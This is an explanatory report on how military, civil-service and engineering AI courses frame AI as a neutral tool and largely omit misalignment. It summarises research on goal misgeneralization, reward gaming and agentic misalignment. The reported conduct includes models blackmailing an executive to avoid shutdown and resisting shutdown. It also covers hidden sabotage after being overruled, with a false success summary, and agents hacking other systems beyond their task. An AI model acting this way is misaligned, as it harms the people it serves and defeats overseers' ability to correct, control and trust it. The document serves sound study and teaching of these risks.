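# AI as a neutral tool: what engineers, military personnel and civil servants are taught about AI risk, and what is left out

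## What does it mean to call AI a neutral tool?

In April 2026, students at the US Army Command and General Staff College, a school for mid-career officers in Kansas, were taking a new 48-hour elective on artificial intelligence. The first day had begun with the question of how many people know how their rifle works. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) quotes the instructor, Lt. Col. Timothy Williams, as saying "AI is just another weapon system." By the end of the course, 130 students had each built an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little guidance along the way, and many planned to take theirs to their next units.

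The comparison with a rifle is a clear example of the neutral tool framing, which presents AI as having no aims of its own and attributes its good or bad effects to the people who use it. Similar wording appears in other professions. *For Instructors*, a library guide from Newgiza University in Egypt, gives teachers of engineering and computing a syllabus paragraph that treats generative AI "as a professional productivity tool". *AI at Work* (2026), an introductory course for civil servants at the U.S. Department of Commerce, which requires all its employees to take AI training, uses the phrase "AI is a tool, and like any tool". The audience for such training is growing fast. National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in May 2026 that the number of AI users in his department had grown from about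 80,000 to about 1.5 million in roughly a year.

AI safety researchers worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. This kind of harm has no obvious place in the neutral-tool framing. An officer who thinks of AI as a rifle still expects breakdowns, because rifles can jam and recruits learn what to do when they do. But the comparison gives that officer no reason to expect that an AI system could function perfectly and still pursue an unintended goal.

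### The value-neutrality thesis

Philosophers were debating whether tools are neutral long before chatbots existed. The claim that they are is called the value-neutrality thesis, and most people who hold it have never felt a need to defend it. Noam Chomsky reportedly said that a hammer "doesn't care" whether its owner builds a house with it or crushes someone's skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry applied the same idea to software, writing in 2018 that no "object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Heyndels (2023) gives both examples in *Technology and Neutrality* and adds that students of engineering, business and computer science sometimes endorse the thesis too. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher wrote that the thesis "gives great succour to inventors and engineers", since it seems to absolve them of responsibility for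 whatever their creations later do.

The fullest explicit defence is by the philosopher Joseph Pitt, and its title takes over a familiar slogan: Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, argues that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values". He defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that moves the person to act. Heyndels sets out the argument that follows in two premises:

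1. If artifacts embodied moral values, we could identify those values in them empirically.
2. We cannot identify moral values in artifacts empirically.

Therefore artifacts do not and cannot embody moral values. A gun has a barrel and a trigger, but examining it will not reveal anyone's endorsement.

Langdon Winner had taken the opposite view more than thirty years earlier. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) considers the claim that we can judge machines and structures by how they "embody specific forms of power and authority", as well as by their efficiency and environmental side effects. His best-known example is a set of parkway bridges by the New York planner Robert Moses, whose design supposedly made parts of the region harder to reach by public transport. If so, the bridges continued to have that effect whatever later drivers intended. Other scholars have since disputed the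 history.

Heyndels shows why that dispute matters less than it seems. The strong form of the thesis says that artifacts cannot have values, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, whether Moses built a bridge for this purpose or some planner merely could have. Heyndels also rejects Pitt's second premise, because we can't describe something as an artifact without saying what it is for. Functions can be studied empirically, as they are in biology and the social sciences, and once we know what a thing is for, we can often tell which values it serves. For example, anyone who works out what the spikes on a city bench are for has found a value in the bench, or at least a policy towards homeless people. Pitt's definition of a value also seems to assume his conclusion, because if a value is an act of endorsing, only people can have one. Heyndels replies that a value is what people endorse,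 such as fairness or loyalty, and that an object can serve or violate it.

A defender of neutrality could instead make the weaker claim that artifacts do embody values, but always conflicting ones that cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could make sense of such a calculation, let alone show that the values always sum to zero.

The strong thesis looks false. But the spiked bench embodies a value without having aims, so someone who gives up the claim that AI is *neutral* can consistently still believe that it is a *tool*.

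### Two criticisms that are easy to confuse

People who object to calling AI a neutral tool may be making either of two criticisms. The values criticism is that tools carry their makers' values and shift power between groups. The goals criticism is that a trained system may pursue goals that nobody chose, not even its makers.

The education scholars Stephanie Smith Budhai and Marie Heath make the values criticism in an interview, *Teaching Students to Think Critically About AI* (Anderson, 2025). Budhai says AI is "not a neutral thing" because someone made it for a purpose and because it learned from the records of a biased society. She describes a pupil who asked an image generator for a girl with brown hair and brown eyes and got girls paler than herself. Heath says she often pushes back against the idea that technology is "just a tool". She argues that a preference for efficiency and for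 the past is built into systems that return the most probable answer. Both recommend asking who built a system, who gains from it and who loses. A teacher could build a whole term around this criticism without mentioning that a system might pursue an unintended goal.

The goals criticism starts from how developers make these systems. According to an article in HSToday, a homeland security publication, a modern machine-learning system develops its own strategies for completing objectives instead of following behaviour written out by programmers, and those objectives can be "mis-specified, learned incorrectly, or executed in unexpected ways". The article adds that this problem gets less attention than malicious actors do. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a popular version of the criticism at Davos in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*,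 he called AI an agent and compared it to a knife that decides for itself whether to slice salad or kill someone. The comparison does not explain why the knife would choose murder, and that explanation has to come from the mechanisms of misalignment, such as a system learning a goal during training that only resembles the intended one.

The two complaints call for different evidence and different remedies. A more representative development team and better data would partly address the values criticism, but they would not settle the goals criticism, since people with admirable values can train a system that learns the wrong thing. The two criticisms can also conflict. Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, objects that the tool metaphor suggests moral neutrality and puts responsibility "squarely on the user". People who want misalignment taught could agree with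 that, but he objects just as much to saying that a system has "gone rogue", because this draws attention away from the companies that built it and the institutions that bought it. A lecturer who followed his advice strictly, and spoke only of algorithmic outputs produced under constraints, would find it awkward to describe an agent that deceives its operators to finish a task.

Garvey's worry about responsibility is fair, but it does not count against the goals criticism. "Goal" here need only mean the outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and the developers who trained the system remain answerable for that. Autonomy also causes confusion. Danaher's essay moves straight from guns, which make a certain kind of killing more likely, to autonomous weapons, which "can kill people by themselves". A weapon that selects and strikes the targets its commander wanted has acted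 alone, but it has done what people intended. It would be misaligned only if it pursued something else.

### Four origins of harm

To find out which of these ideas a course contains, we need to sort the harms it discusses. The usual starting point is to distinguish misuse from accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called this distinction "a prevailing approach". Misuse meant people using AI unethically, such as by making deepfakes for political disruption. Accidents meant systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

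"Accident" is too broad a category for training materials. It covers both a chatbot that invents a court case and an AI agent that conceals what it has done, and advice for dealing with the chatbot may be useless against the agent. "Misuse" is also too broad if it covers both careless employees and outside hackers. Sorting harms by origin gives four categories.

| Origin | Where the harm starts | Example | What a careful user can do |
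|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person uses an AI system maliciously or carelessly | An official pastes confidential plans into a public chatbot | Follow the rules on data and purpose |
| Attack | An outsider tampers with the system or tricks it | A hacker gets an AI filter to pass a dangerous file as safe | Limit access and report oddities |
| Output error | The system gives false, biased or unreliable output | A draft report cites a study that does not exist | Check the output before relying on it |
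| Misalignment | The system pursues something its developers and users did not intend | An agent with orders to make a program pass its tests quietly rewrites the tests | Often little, if the result looks right |

The last column shows why the division matters for training. An honest, discreet and thorough employee has done most of what anyone could ask about the harms in the first three rows. But in the fourth row, the same employee may check the result, find that every test passes, and approve it.

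These categories are not always easy to tell apart. Some writers keep "misuse" for intentional harm, but the wider sense, which includes carelessness, suits workplace training better because so much of that training warns against carelessness. If an outsider hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the cause is an attack, even though the agent's behavior may look exactly like misalignment. Output error can be even harder to distinguish from misalignment. A model may state a falsehood because it predicted badly or because its training rewarded answers that people liked, and it is rarely possible to tell which from one false answer.

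Negligence by developers has no row of its own because it seems better to treat it as a possible factor in any of the four origins than as a fifth. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter put negligent but unintended catastrophes between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that calling something an "accident" still allows for blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

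What Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure needs similar treatment. They objected that the categories of misuse and accident cover only the last step before the harm and leave out the incentives that led up to it. Their example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Technology can also do harm without misuse or failure. On one interpretation of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains ran as their builders intended. The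 four origins have the same weakness as misuse and accident, because they describe where the harm starts and leave out the pressures behind it. A course may cover those pressures very well and still contain nothing about misalignment, so structural risk needs a separate note.

### Absent, named or explained

Course materials can treat misalignment at three levels.

The idea that an AI system could pursue unintended ends is *absent* when training materials contain nothing about it. The staff checklist in the Australian Government's *AI in government* (2025), a training module for public servants, has four headings: accuracy, bias, sensitivity and transparency. An employee could work through all four without coming across the idea.

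It is *named* when the term or a description of the behaviour appears without an explanation of how the behaviour comes about. The Commerce Department course reaches this level with one sentence on models that "scheme".

It is *explained with a mechanism* when a student could learn from the materials why a system built in good faith might pursue the wrong thing. This doesn't depend on length. The sentence in HSToday about objectives that systems learn incorrectly would just about qualify, while three pages of alarming anecdotes might not.

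The scale deliberately excludes whether a teacher uses the word "tool". The Commerce Department calls AI a tool and mentions scheming in the same document, and a lecturer could open with the rifle comparison and then spend an hour on how AI differs from a rifle. Avoiding the word doesn't mean that a teacher covers misalignment, either. A 2024 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a classroom AI adviser as "a partner, not a tool". It means that the adviser asks its user good questions and stimulates thought, but "partner" if anything invites more trust than "tool" does.

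Calling AI a "tool" can also be a rule about how people should use it. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, published by Marine Corps University, recommends changing doctrine and training so that the services employ AI "as a tool" and do not let it make the final decision. Anyone who recommends this already recognizes that AI, unlike a hammer, could take over the decision. "AI is a tool" may therefore describe the technology, instruct the user, or do both, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text.

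### What a syllabus cannot show

Rating courses this way relies on documents, and much teaching is never written down. The rifle comparison at Fort Leavenworth is public only because the college's press office wrote a story about the class. Lt. Col. Kelly Ihme, who teaches AI workshops for National Guard units, tells her students that AI is "really, really good predictive math", according to National Guard Magazine. She has put her course material online, but readers can't learn from slides what she says when a student asks whether an agent could deceive its user. Other Guard instructors may say something quite different, because the states run their own training.

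Many courses require a login. The Marine Corps made a 45-minute Basic AI Course compulsory in 2026, but Marines take it on an internal system, and DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates basic AI training course for all troops* (2026) describes it from an official notice. British civil servants use a staff account to reach their four 15-minute modules, according to the UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025), and each department adds its own activities. Classified or restricted military courses may cover misalignment in depth, but outsiders can't know. The closest thing to a general description is Military.com's *Military Implications in the Age of AI* (2025), which says that AI training for service members mostly concerns what AI "can do for us" and ways to use it as a tool, though this is one contributor's impression and is not based on a count of courses.

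Public copies also go out of date. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes its staff module for transparency, but in its *Guidance for staff training on AI* it tells public servants not to download the public files and to use internal platforms, where they will receive updates. The files in *2026 AI Training*, from the US government's personnel office (OPM), are date-stamped August 2025. Instructors at Fort Leavenworth already plan to move some of the elective's lessons into the core course that all students take.

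These gaps weaken some of the evidence more than the rest. A rating of "absent" is reliable for a particular document on a particular date, but it is much weaker evidence of what students heard, because a lecturer may raise a topic that the document omits. A rating of "explained" may overstate what students were taught, since a lecturer may run out of time before the week on misalignment. Both problems are smallest for compulsory self-paced modules, which have no lecturer, so the text on the screen is very nearly all of the teaching.

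## What are goal misgeneralization and agentic misalignment?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system learns the wrong goal even though its developers rewarded the right one. Agentic misalignment occurs when an AI agent deliberately takes a harmful action that nobody requested, either to reach a goal or to avoid being replaced. A misgeneralized goal could lead to agentic misalignment, but so could other faults in training. Researchers have studied goal misgeneralization mostly in small video games and agentic misalignment mostly in simulated offices, so the evidence for each has different weaknesses.

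### Two goals that fit the same training

Many AI systems learn partly by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning and the scoring rule a reward function. Even if the developers choose a reward function, R, that is high exactly when the system does what they want, the system can still go wrong in four steps.

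1. A second reward function, R′, agrees with R in every training situation. Nobody wrote R′ down, and nobody needs to have thought of it.
2. Now take two policies, meaning two rules for choosing actions. Policy π pursues R, and policy π′ pursues R′. Since R and R′ agree throughout training, π and π′ earn identical scores, and more training of the same kind cannot separate them.
3. Something other than the score therefore settles which policy the system ends up with. Often it is the one that is easier to learn, and chance plays a part too.
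4. Later, the system meets a situation in which R and R′ disagree. If it has learned π′, it goes on acting skilfully, and scores well by R′ and badly by R.

For example, a robot might start on square 5 of a ten-square corridor and receive 10 points from the reward function R for picking up a coin. In every training level, the coin is on square 10. One policy is to go to the coin, and another is to walk right to the end of the corridor. Both policies earn 10 points per level, so each has 10,000 points after 1,000 levels.

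When the coin is placed at random on one of the nine squares other than the start, the coin-seeking policy still averages 10. The right-walking policy picks up the coin only when it is on squares 6 to 10, which is five cases in nine, so it averages 10 × 5/9, or about 5.56. But it gets a perfect score under R′, which rewards reaching the right-hand end.

| Policy | Average reward when the coin is always on square 10 | Average reward when the coin is anywhere | Average reward when 2% of training coins are scattered |
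|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Walk right | 10 | 5.56 | 9.91 |

Both policies would get perfect scores on a thousand unseen levels of the usual kind. Even in the new kind of level, the right-walking robot gets the coin more than half the time, which an examiner could easily mistake for moderate competence at the intended task.

The last column shows a partial remedy. If the developers scatter the coin in 20 of the 1,000 training levels, the right-walking policy will miss it in about nine of them. Its average score drops by less than 1%, but the policies' scores now differ, so training can favour the one that scores higher.

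### The coin experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in a neural network. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right beside a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

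As in the corridor, an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a 2023 repeat of the experiment in *CoinRun*, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned not to get stuck or killed on the way.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further. But the original 100,000 levels already varied in almost every respect except the coin's position, so a developer has to work out beforehand which kind of variety matters.

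Finding out which wrong goal the agent had learned also took further experiments. "Run right" and "run to the wall" fit the evidence equally well until the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the part of the system that estimates how good a position is gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The two components had learned different substitutes for the reward, even though they were trained on it together.

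Other games gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it picked the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, but its training mazes always had plenty of chests and few keys, so collecting keys worked as a substitute for the real objective. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

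To judge whether such behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, the researchers proposed a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. The path came either from something pursuing a reward or from a fixed set of reflexes. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it scores badly in the new setting and the reward-pursuing explanation fits better. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading efficiently for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had merely got lost. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

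### A definition that covers chatbots

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term to cover any learning system, including ones that do not learn from rewards. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting still has the abilities that the intended task requires, but its behaviour fits a different task. The paper provisionally counts a system as having an ability if a little tuning would bring it out. Under this definition, the system need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue one, so the definition does not depend on any view about machine minds.

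Their clearest example came from a system that other researchers had built for a different purpose. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training an expert bot often led the way. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe its own score. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

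Another agent collected apples, and shields to protect itself from monsters. It was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

The most familiar-looking case involved Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten worked algebra examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values, but asking at least one question first was also consistent with every example.

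None of this shows how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and that such examples are weak evidence of how likely it is. There is also little evidence from recent models. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. Only one concerned goal misgeneralization, and Uuk and colleagues doubted that the behaviour it reported was a case of it. The mechanism is well established in small systems, but nobody has a good estimate of how often it occurs in the chatbots and agents that professionals use.

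### How it differs from loopholes and mistakes

People often confuse goal misgeneralization with specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective while defeating its purpose. Both produce systems that do the wrong thing well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment in which developers wanted a model to give correct answers but rewarded it for human evaluators' approval. The model became better at convincing the evaluators that its answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

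Developers can distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by how the system scores on their own reward. A system that games its specification scores highly because the reward was wrong. If the reward was right but the agent learned to pursue something else, its score drops once circumstances change. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as incorrect in specification gaming and underspecified in goal misgeneralization. The remedy for specification gaming is a better measure, while goal misgeneralization requires more varied training. Some systems may need both, since, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, developers can specify a goal imperfectly and then find that it also generalizes badly.

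It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from goal misgeneralization or from a faulty training signal. InstructGPT, an early chatbot model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization. They thought training had included few harmful requests and so had taught the model simply to be informative. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the training signal was at fault.

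There is somewhat more evidence of specification gaming in language models than of goal misgeneralization. Uuk and colleagues reviewed a study in which models practised on tasks with progressively easier loopholes. Some then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in under 1% of trials, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls loophole-finding a leading concern among people who design tests for AI systems.

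An ordinary output error, such as an invented citation, is a failure of ability. Shah and colleagues caused a similar failure in the sphere-visiting agent by turning its view upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which would usually have scored about zero points. When it instead followed the misleading bot, it scored much less than zero because it did the wrong task skilfully.

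For the same reason, progress in AI is less comforting here than it is with output errors, which tend to become rarer as models become more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a good model of the world and a biased model of what is desirable. If developers improve only its model of the world, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

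### The blackmail experiments

The best-known experiments on agentic misalignment come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 leading models from several developers by placing them in fictional companies. In the main scenario, a model worked as an email agent with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It could learn from the company's messages that an executive intended to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and was having an affair.

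Nobody asked the model to act on either fact, but in many runs it wrote to the executive and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers varied the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. When they removed the conflict and assured the model that it would stay in operation, no model they tested resorted to blackmail. Explicit instructions against harmful behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. In a second scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. In a third, which the researchers considered extremely contrived, many models cancelled an emergency alert that would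 have saved the executive's life.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of the blackmail in Anthropic's own training. They concluded that the training had not rewarded blackmail but had left a gap, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools. When the scenario placed it in an office with email access and a looming deadline, the model apparently treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in such stories tend to. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

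The blackmail loosely resembles the coin experiment, since good behaviour held up in the situations that training had covered and broke down in one that it had not. But nobody has identified a clear substitute goal, an R′, that the chat training and the blackmail have in common, so the blackmail is not a proven case of goal misgeneralization.

### Were the scenarios contrived?

Critics have argued that behavior in experiments like these reflects the script more than the model. Uuk and colleagues point out that the scenarios made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal. A model that acted harmfully may have been solving the problem as posed, or playing a role, without any general tendency to protect itself. Some models also justified their actions by the good of the company rather than their own survival.

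In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this gives much reason to expect future models to resist when a catastrophe is at stake. To show why, he examines another well-known experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

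The models behind these figures had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that the shutdown was more than an interruption. When told to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, and none of them resisted. Thorstad concludes that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions, and that most of the rest came from a single model.

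His argument works well against the shutdown experiment. It is less effective against the blackmail, because an instruction to promote American industry cannot be read as including a threat to an executive's marriage. One version of the 2025 study also casts doubt on the suspicion that models were merely playing along with an obvious test. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. What a model writes about its own reasoning is not always reliable, but a model that was only playing along should have resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that it was being tested.

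More generally, these experiments were designed to find failures, not to measure how often they happen, so the 96% figure is not a forecast of what would happen in an office. They can still show that a behaviour is possible, and that an ordinary assignment and an awkward set of emails are enough to cause it. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is small. They add that fully realistic evidence may never be available for the most dangerous behaviours, since no responsible researcher would let a model attempt them on real people.

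### Measured rates and real incidents in 2026

The original blackmail test is now a poor guide to current models, because developers have trained against the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues describe how such training can make test results misleading. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations much like those in the tests. Its average misalignment rate on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

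Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and improved behaviour more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A low score on a well-known test may therefore show only that the model has learned to pass it.

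In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at a fictional AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but the project leader has overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the model interfered anyway. They distinguished models that told the team what they had done from those that hid it.

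| Model | Runs with hidden sabotage (of 20) | Runs with open but unauthorized interference (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

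With only 20 runs, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, and a count of 11 with a rate of about 34% to 74%. The researchers had also refined the scenario mainly against two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low count for another model may only mean that nobody had found a version that would elicit the behavior. Still, every model overrode its instructions at least twice, and nearly all did so openly.

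It has become harder and more important to tell when a model suspects it is being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation, more than any other model's. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes tests that models cannot distinguish from real use among its priorities.

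Real incidents have begun to weaken the objection that experiments on agentic misalignment are contrived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, stated that models did not consistently show such behaviour outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe a later, well-publicized case in which a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

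In a more serious case, agents at OpenAI hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR investigated the hacking and classed it as a "misalignment incident". The agents had recognized that the attack was outside what anyone intended, but carried on. One of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The paper also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome alone, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident, but here investigators had the agent's own acknowledgement that it was exceeding its task.

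Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report of 4 December. It is uncertain whether the law covers such cases. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts testing done for research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

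### What a user can and cannot see

Goal misgeneralization can cause harm without a bad actor, a careless colleague or a wrong answer, which is where most workplace advice about AI assumes harm starts. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user, Alice, always met her friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants instead of arranging what Alice prefers. Its bookings were faultless as long as Alice preferred restaurants. In their scenario, it keeps booking tables when the pandemic arrives and falsely assures her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

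Alice's long record of good bookings does not protect her, because every booking fits both goals. She would do better to ask what has changed since the assistant learned its job. This helps only partly, because too many things stay constant during training for anyone to list them all.

Agentic misalignment can be hard to detect because the final product may look right. In one run of the laboratory scenario that Lynch and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a hidden change so that the experiment still ran but had no effect. The job finished on time, the logs showed no errors, and the agent posted a routine summary reporting success. A conscientious reviewer who read the summary and confirmed that the output existed would have approved it.

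The agent admitted what it had done when the project leader asked pointed questions about the process, including whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary had left out any changes. Users can ask similar questions, but an agent that has already hidden something may not answer honestly. An independent record of which files the agent changed and which systems it contacted is better evidence, if the employer keeps one and somebody knows to look at it.

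## What do engineering and computing courses teach about AI risk?

Engineers and programmers usually set up the logs that show what an AI agent actually did, so it matters whether their courses explain why anyone would need to check them. Most of the evidence comes from syllabus studies, in which researchers collect course outlines and count the topics listed. These studies suggest that few computing courses cover AI ethics, the moral and social problems that AI raises. Those that do usually spend one or two sessions on it, and their most common topics are bias, privacy, transparency and social impact. It is much harder to tell how many courses teach misalignment, because most of the researchers had no category for it.

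### How many courses cover AI ethics?

In *How AI Ethics is Taught*, Aljedaani and Parthasarathy (2026) examined 955 public syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities. They found AI ethics content in 83, or about 9%. Most often, a broader technical course covered it in one or two sessions.

In a similar review, *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) started from the country's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and gathered 3,395 computing syllabi. Where a course did not mention AI ethics by name, they searched its learning outcomes for related themes such as fairness, privacy and safety. Only 75 courses (2.2%) had substantive AI ethics content. About 45 of these gave it a single session, 15 gave it two, ten gave it a week of three to five sessions, and five were devoted to it entirely.

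The US figure of 9% and the Indian figure of 2.2% aren't directly comparable. The US review counted only AI-related courses, while the Indian total included computing courses generally, many of which would have little reason to mention AI. The count of 75 Indian courses may also be too low, because fewer than half of the 100 Indian institutions published detailed course information.

There is no clear sign that coverage has grown. *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) describes an earlier survey of 186 courses on AI, machine learning and data science at 20 leading US computer science departments, which found an ethics topic in 36 of the courses and in only 12% of the technical ones. The more recent 9% is not good evidence of a decline, because the two teams used different samples and the earlier one counted generously. Garrett and colleagues also looked closely at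 20 technical courses that included ethics. Most left it to the last two classes, and one listed it as something to discuss "if time allows".

Students may not have to learn a topic even if the syllabus lists it. Mittal and colleagues found no syllabus that described an assessment specifically on AI ethics. *The Ethical Skills We Are Not Teaching* (2022) analysed 503 university courses on AI, ethics and society and judged that 84.69% described their learning outcomes poorly. Wiese, Patil and colleagues reviewed published teaching experiments in *AI Ethics Education* (2025) and found that many assessed students mainly to produce research results, without using methods known to help students learn.

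A study's findings also depend on what it counts. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites a review which found that 33% of 250 computing programmes required a separate ethics course. The reviewers deliberately left out ethics taught inside technical courses, where the US and Indian reviews found most of it. A similar but more serious problem affects misalignment.

### Could these studies have found misalignment?

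If a syllabus study reports nothing about misalignment, that is evidence that the courses omit it only if the researchers had a category that could include it. One way to check is to see which of each study's categories, if any, would cover a class on a topic such as agents that deceive their operators.

The Indian review comes closest to having a category for misalignment. One of its eight categories is "AI safety and robustness", which Mittal and colleagues found in 12 of the 75 courses (16%). But "safety" here mostly means reliability, security and resistance to inputs designed to fool a system, which correspond to output error and attack among the four origins of harm. The category also includes safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep systems from doing damage as they learn and could well involve misalignment.

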